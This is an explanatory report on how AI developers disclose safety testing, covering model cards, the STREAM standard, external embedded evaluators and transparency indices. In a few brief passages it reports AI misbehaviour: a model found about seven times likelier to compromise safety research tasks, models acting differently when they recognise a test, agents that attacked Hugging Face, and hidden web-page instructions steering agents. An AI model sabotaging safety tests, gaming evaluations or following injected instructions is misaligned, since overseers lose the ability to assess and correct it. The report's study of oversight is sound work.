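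## Safety reports on individual AI models

A developer's safety framework covers all of its most capable models. To learn how dangerous a particular model is, readers need its model report (also called a system card or model card), which the developer publishes with the model to describe its testing and safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish these reports.

The idea dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a short "model card" describing its intended uses and how well it worked under different conditions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this template suits today's models poorly. The template has a section on ethics but none for safety tests, and it doesn't prompt developers to link each claimed ability to a particular test and the settings they used.

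Many developers also left much of the template empty. Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A reader would need those neglected sections to judge whether a model was safe to use. Most of the cards came from small developers and researchers, so the study is more useful as history than as evidence about the leading companies.

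The leading companies now write far more, with some reports well over a hundred pages long, and they add to these reports after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate addenda and updates for its GPT-6 models, so a reader may need several documents to find out how the company tested a single model.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The most detailed comparison of model reports concerns tests for chemical and biological weapons risk. It uses STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

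- the threat the test relates to, the results that would suggest danger or safety, and an example question
- the number and type of questions, and how the developer graded the answers
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools the testers used
- the scores and their uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it

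Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a typical test has to meet at most 23.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, then all three settled the disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports against their own idea of good practice.

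Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met for at least one test in the reports, another eight were at best partly met, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. The companies were informative about different things, as they were in the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored. Each company could therefore make its reports more informative by copying its competitors' best practices, even though imitation usually spreads generic text.

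Three of the missing items matter most to an outside reader. None of the reports included an example test question. None fully described elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. None stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but a reader could not work out how several results would combine into a higher risk rating.

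These findings cover one kind of risk and come from three reports on models that their developers have long since replaced. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports, so the average report in 2025 was probably worse. They had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

### One result readers can interpret and one they can't

The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Anthropic described as covering biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. As Reed and colleagues point out, a reader can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was a brief summary or detailed instructions. A high score could therefore mean that the model was dangerous or that it could recall textbook facts.

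The small number of questions also makes the score hard to interpret. If each question was marked simply right or wrong, a score of 60% on 33 questions would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Readers would have learned much more from an example question, with the pathogen's name removed, than from another decimal place in the score.

A description of the test method can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. The equal scores suggest no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models may have reached the highest score that version could usefully measure. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later required models to identify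 every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Outsiders can interpret the second pair of scores because they know what the models had to do and that both faced the same harder task. OpenAI's figures were just as precise, and it named the version it used, but it didn't explain how that choice might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI's omission was more a gap in explanation than a breach of a known rule.

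In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The expert score on one test came from a harder version, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it would give most readers a very different idea of the risk.

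### Agents without reports of their own

A detailed report on a model may contain little about the products that companies build with it. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and permission for actions such as making purchases or editing files. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at several universities, covers 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of that year.

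Developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 agents, according to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testing for 23. Agents that browse the web had the most missing information, with no public answer in 64% of the safety-related fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also operate with the least human supervision, which makes their mistakes the hardest to catch.

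Leon Staufer, who led the update, told the university that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the underlying model. The criticism is reasonable because a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still follow a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. But the index recorded what developers made public, so it can't show which of them tested their agents and kept the results private.

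### Specific text that outsiders can't check

Long reports can still be vague, and specific ones can still be impossible to check. Three invented sentences show the difference:

| Sentence in a model report | Specific | Checkable by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model extensively for biological risks." | No | No |
| "The model scored 71% on our private test of 33 questions." | Yes | No |
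| "The model scored 71% on a public test, using the published answers and the settings below." | Yes | Yes |

The first sentence is boilerplate. The second is specific enough that no competitor could print it unchanged, and a program that counts names and figures would score it much higher. But readers still have to take the developer's word for it. More figures would not fix this separate problem. To check the claim, outsiders need the test and its settings, or someone they trust has to examine them.

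Missing settings are very common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. They looked for a few basic details needed to run a test again, such as the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. An outsider who sets the maximum length too low, for example, may get a lower score than the developer reported because the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer.

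When a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a model's result on the same test, the outside organisation supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer supplied none. The zero may partly reflect how the database collects results. It takes many of them from leaderboards and standard files, so it could miss a setting that a developer gives in an appendix. The data cover all kinds of tests, not only safety tests.

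Results were rarely repeated independently, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences probably come from legitimate choices of method, but nobody can tell which without the test settings.

In 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found the same problem in a current report. Their review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large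 computing budgets or versions of the model that the public can't use. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

Simula's researchers also objected to how Anthropic presented some bad news. The UK government's AI testers had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but under a reassuring headline. The Simula researchers call this the clearest case of the card making the model look better than the evidence warranted, though they found comparable problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

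The seven-fold figure was specific and came from an independent source, so a check for boilerplate would not have flagged it, but a hurried reader could still miss it. Anthropic also disclosed less than before about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The researchers still thought it more open on that subject than OpenAI or Google, which suggests that a reader learns little from knowing that one report is better than its competitors'.

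### Outside testers in developers' reports

Developers have tried to make their reports more credible by quoting outside testers. In a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the groups that had tested o3. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It therefore chose which findings readers saw and where they appeared.

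Some testers publish their own findings. SecureBio, for example, releases its assessment alongside the company's report when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that the company can't take the findings out of context. This doesn't help if the tester saw too little of the model.

Outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn by prompting a model.

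For these reasons, several testers have asked to work inside the companies. Some evidence suggests that this turns up things a company has missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

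### METR's reports on Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

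The limits of this bargain became clear three weeks later, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had begun the work in August, using internal records and interviews. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

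Readers can see that conclusion but little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is rarely true of a company's own report.

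The assessment also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

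The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording left out the company's doubt. Anthropic's statement was short, numerical and particular to the company, so it was good disclosure by any measure of specificity. Only someone who had read both versions could see that the statement sounded more certain than the company was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement is useful to readers because developers otherwise make this kind of judgement alone.

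Outside checking has not made the evidence itself public, so readers now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster.

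### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

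Apollo's arrangement involves six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a shorter project, which lasts six weeks from early December. The conditions differ in ways that will affect what the public learns:

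| Arrangement | What the assessor may publish | What the company may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence | Non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess and the effect of any redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
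| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could keep Apollo from publishing an employee's warning that no document supports.

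The ban on results from internal-only models is a bigger limitation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so Transluce might not be allowed to publish findings about a similar problem. Its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on unpublished findings.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include a period to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, since attackers can't exploit it.

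Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the programme falls short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

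The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the project, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish findings as the project progresses.

METR has published the most so far, including reports on Anthropic and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses several developers together. Each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in that report. The OpenAI projects are too new to judge by their results. A good early test will be whether the assessors publish anything OpenAI would have preferred to leave out.

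### The case for withholding hazardous detail

Developers have strong reasons to keep some test material private. Questions about making a biological weapon, published with the correct answers, could help someone make one, and a description of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards could help others get past them too. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because future models may learn the answers in training and score well without having the underlying skill.

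Companies sometimes withhold more than these arguments justify. A developer would not help anyone build a weapon by stating the number of questions, the scores of human experts or the result that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues think that developers can usually publish even an example question if they remove the most sensitive words, and that publishing one question does little to spoil a test. Elicitation is harder to disclose, because the details may help attackers and have commercial value.

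The usual compromise is to publish a summary and show the rest to a trusted party. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for models that companies use internally, with fuller details going to regulators and outside evaluators through secure channels. STREAM also lets a developer omit sensitive details and still meet a criterion if an outside party confirms them. Similarly, readers of an assured sustainability report see the assurer's opinion but not the records behind it.

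Outside review of a redacted report works best when the reviewer explains the reason for each redaction. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is commercial, though it also concerns safety for anyone who worries about a race between companies. A reader who sees only a blank space can't tell whether text was removed for that reason or to keep a weapon recipe out of print.

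## Public scoring of AI companies' transparency

Each developer decides what its model reports contain, so two reports often include different tests and leave different gaps. Since 2023, outside researchers have put the same questions to many AI companies and published the scores. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the best-known project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index's three editions now give some evidence on whether comparison has that effect.

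### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies that develop such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release.

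For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and asked each to submit a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven submitted one. The researchers chose six other important companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and compiled reports for them from public documents, partly with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their initial scores and could object, correct an answer or add information.

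To earn the point for one indicator, a company has to disclose all the methods it uses to process the data it has gathered for training. IBM earned the point with a list of eight steps, which appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. For example, IBM removes duplicates, malware, code without a permissive licence, and web pages from sites known to share pirated or harmful material, and it keeps only text in 12 named languages.

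In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered the same question by saying that it uses "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The scorers found no substantive information in this and gave no point. The answer is boilerplate because any developer could write it. The indicator works much like a specificity requirement, except that the only penalty for a generic answer is a lower score.

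### Why scores rose in 2024

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. A company could use its report to publish facts for the first time, and the researchers noted whether each answer was new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, gives the size of IBM's training data as 2.5 trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads) and notes that this was already public.

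Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of it earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, four points above the 2023 figure. By this rough calculation, asking companies for reports accounts for up to four-fifths of the rise. The share is uncertain because the two averages cover different groups of companies.

Some of the new information was substantial. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power and which hardware they used for training. Others clarified that they had not used human workers to create training data, or explained how they enforced their usage rules. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

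Companies therefore say more when someone asks them precise questions and publishes the answers. It is harder to know whether the ranking adds to this effect, because companies received the questions and the ranking together, but the 2025 response stage suggests that it does. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. Some of these changes only explained existing disclosures, but companies that had already answered every question evidently found more to say once they saw a low score.

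### Why the 2025 fall is hard to interpret

In 2025 the average fell to 41. Companies did score worse, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says, but much of the fall has other causes.

The researchers had kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with stricter rules. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

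The group of companies had also changed. Four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5 points. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing, including that year's top scorer, and those five had averaged a little over 60. Comparing the same companies in both years gives a much smaller fall:

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
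| The nine in both editions | about 55 | 49 | about −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | about 56 | 54 | about −2 |

The last row excludes Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company, partly because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one. Among the other seven, large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

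Withdrawn disclosures are better evidence of changed conduct because they let us compare the same company's answers on the same subject. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it had used, and the energy use and carbon emissions that resulted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used for training, but for its newer model it gave only the type and the total hours of use. These companies plainly had the information or could have got it. But Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't count all the withdrawals against all the additions, so the cases don't show the net change across the industry.

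Participation also fell, with only 30% of contacted companies submitting a report in 2025, down from 74%. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so. The researchers scored Anthropic and xAI even though they declined, but Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined and do not appear in the ranking. In the economic models, readers assume the worst of a silent company, but readers of this ranking may not notice that a company is missing.

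The index's website showed no newer edition as of July 2026. The next one could show more about the effect of law than of scoring, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The researchers aligned their data indicators with the official template for that summary.

### Why large developers score in the middle

Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that argued against fixed safety thresholds. They are Anthropic (46 points), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). All five rank near the middle, as does DeepSeek, a non-member that scored 32. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

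This is plausible, but scores can't reveal motives. Meta came first in 2023 and has since lost 23 points, which would be surprising if it watched its rank closely. The five companies also share other traits that would produce middling scores. They have enough staff to write detailed usage policies, which earn points in the index's section on what happens after release, but they also have valuable secrets about how they train their models. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

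Refusals have at least become more visible. Anthropic responded to 27 indicators with one stock sentence that called the information proprietary, and Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33. A repeated refusal is still boilerplate, but readers learn more from it than from silence, because they know the company considered the question and chose not to answer.

IBM, which scored 95, has different incentives. Its customers are businesses, which may compare suppliers' data sources and risks before they buy. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* publicises the score and quotes a manager who says the company has always pitched itself to customers by showing them "how the sausage is made". IBM probably also has less to lose from disclosure, since it says its model cost only $10 million in total, and rivals at the frontier would learn little from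 its methods. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the researchers say these did not affect the scores.

At release, 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the product, but only four published results from tests of their risks. Eight listed the safeguards they added in the later stages of training, but only three published evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

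### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do about safety as well as what they publish. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

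Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which has published a framework. The institute concluded that companies had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SaferAI also gave the framework texts low scores. The institute's reviewers also criticised leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

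Eight companies appear in both indexes, which allows a rough check on whether transparency and safety practice go together:

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | F |
| xAI | 14 | F |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 based on the unrounded safety scores. The main exception is DeepSeek, which earned transparency points for technical details about its model but failed on safety. The similarity doesn't prove that more open companies are safer, because the experts relied heavily on published documents and could give little credit for precautions that a company kept private. The comparison also covers only eight companies and leaves out IBM, the most transparent of all, which is not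 in the safety index.

It is also hard to tell whether the grades changed what companies did. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and the institute credits it with publishing a more detailed framework. But the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, which would have given Meta a reason to write one anyway.

### Reporting without individual scores

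Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, takes a gentler approach. The main ratings in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* compare a group of leaders with the rest of the field instead of ranking each company. The report covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents about the use and effects of foundation models.

The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing information about usage, and the rest lagged behind. The leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and breaches of their policies, while the others had made little. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Partnership on AI also found that companies increasingly share information in private, which may help governments and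 other companies respond to threats but leaves the public with less to compare. Partnership on AI recommends common standards for reporting environmental effects because companies currently report them in different ways.

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI. Companies answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD neither verifies nor scores their answers. The safety index includes reporting under this framework among its indicators, so a company may gain some credit for taking part.

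A common questionnaire should make answers easier to find, but it probably can't make them specific. It probably can't even make them easy to compare, since CDP's climate questionnaire hasn't. The Hiroshima framework could still help researchers separate the effect of being asked from the effect of being ranked. They could apply the transparency index's rules to companies' answers under the framework, on subjects that both cover. If the same companies were consistently vaguer when nobody was scoring them, that would be good evidence that public comparison matters.

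### What the scores reward

The transparency index drew strong criticism from its first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of the open-model developer EleutherAI, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 in 2023, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Releasing a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, was worth only three points in total. The critics or their institutions had worked on a model that they thought the index had scored unfairly, but their complaint that it gave too little credit for openness was reasonable.

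The researchers have since partly addressed this. They tightened many indicators, and a company must now publish the code and prompts for its tests before it can claim that outsiders can repeat them. Openly releasing a model's weights still directly earns only one point.

Lambert and colleagues also predicted that companies would win by hiring people to write documentation for each indicator, which would favour large companies. The 2025 results only partly support this. Google, Amazon and Meta could easily afford the staff but scored far below Writer, a start-up with 72 points. Still, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. The gap was much smaller, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators for things the researchers could find without the company's help, such as a public list of changes to the model. Much of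 the overall gap therefore seems to come from facts that companies published only because they took part.

Another objection is that a company can earn points for disclosing poor practices. One indicator covers data workers' pay, location and protections, and a company also gets the point if it discloses that it does not know these things. This is defensible in a transparency index because the admission is informative, but it means the total score does not measure how responsibly a company acts.

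The people who design a score also decide what counts. In the safety index, the information sharing area includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could publish detailed safety results and still disagree with the statement. The panel's experts can recognise an empty policy that meets a checklist, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace a C+ to particular decisions as easily as they can trace a point in the transparency index.

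Companies have begun to tailor their answers to the indicators. The researchers gave them an example of a good answer to each question, and almost every answer from IBM follows the example's format. Asked about payments for licensed data, IBM said only that it paid three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth prohibited disclosure. The statement about the fourth supplier nearly repeats the example, and IBM got the point. IBM also earned three points for saying that it had acquired no new data from human workers, because two further questions about such workers then did not apply.

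An answer that follows the example can still be informative. IBM also named the four suppliers, which no other company did, and a shared format makes answers easier to compare. But the safeguards against gaming are weaker than for restaurant grades. A hygiene inspector visits the kitchen, while the index's scorers judge whether an answer contains the required facts but don't check whether they are true.
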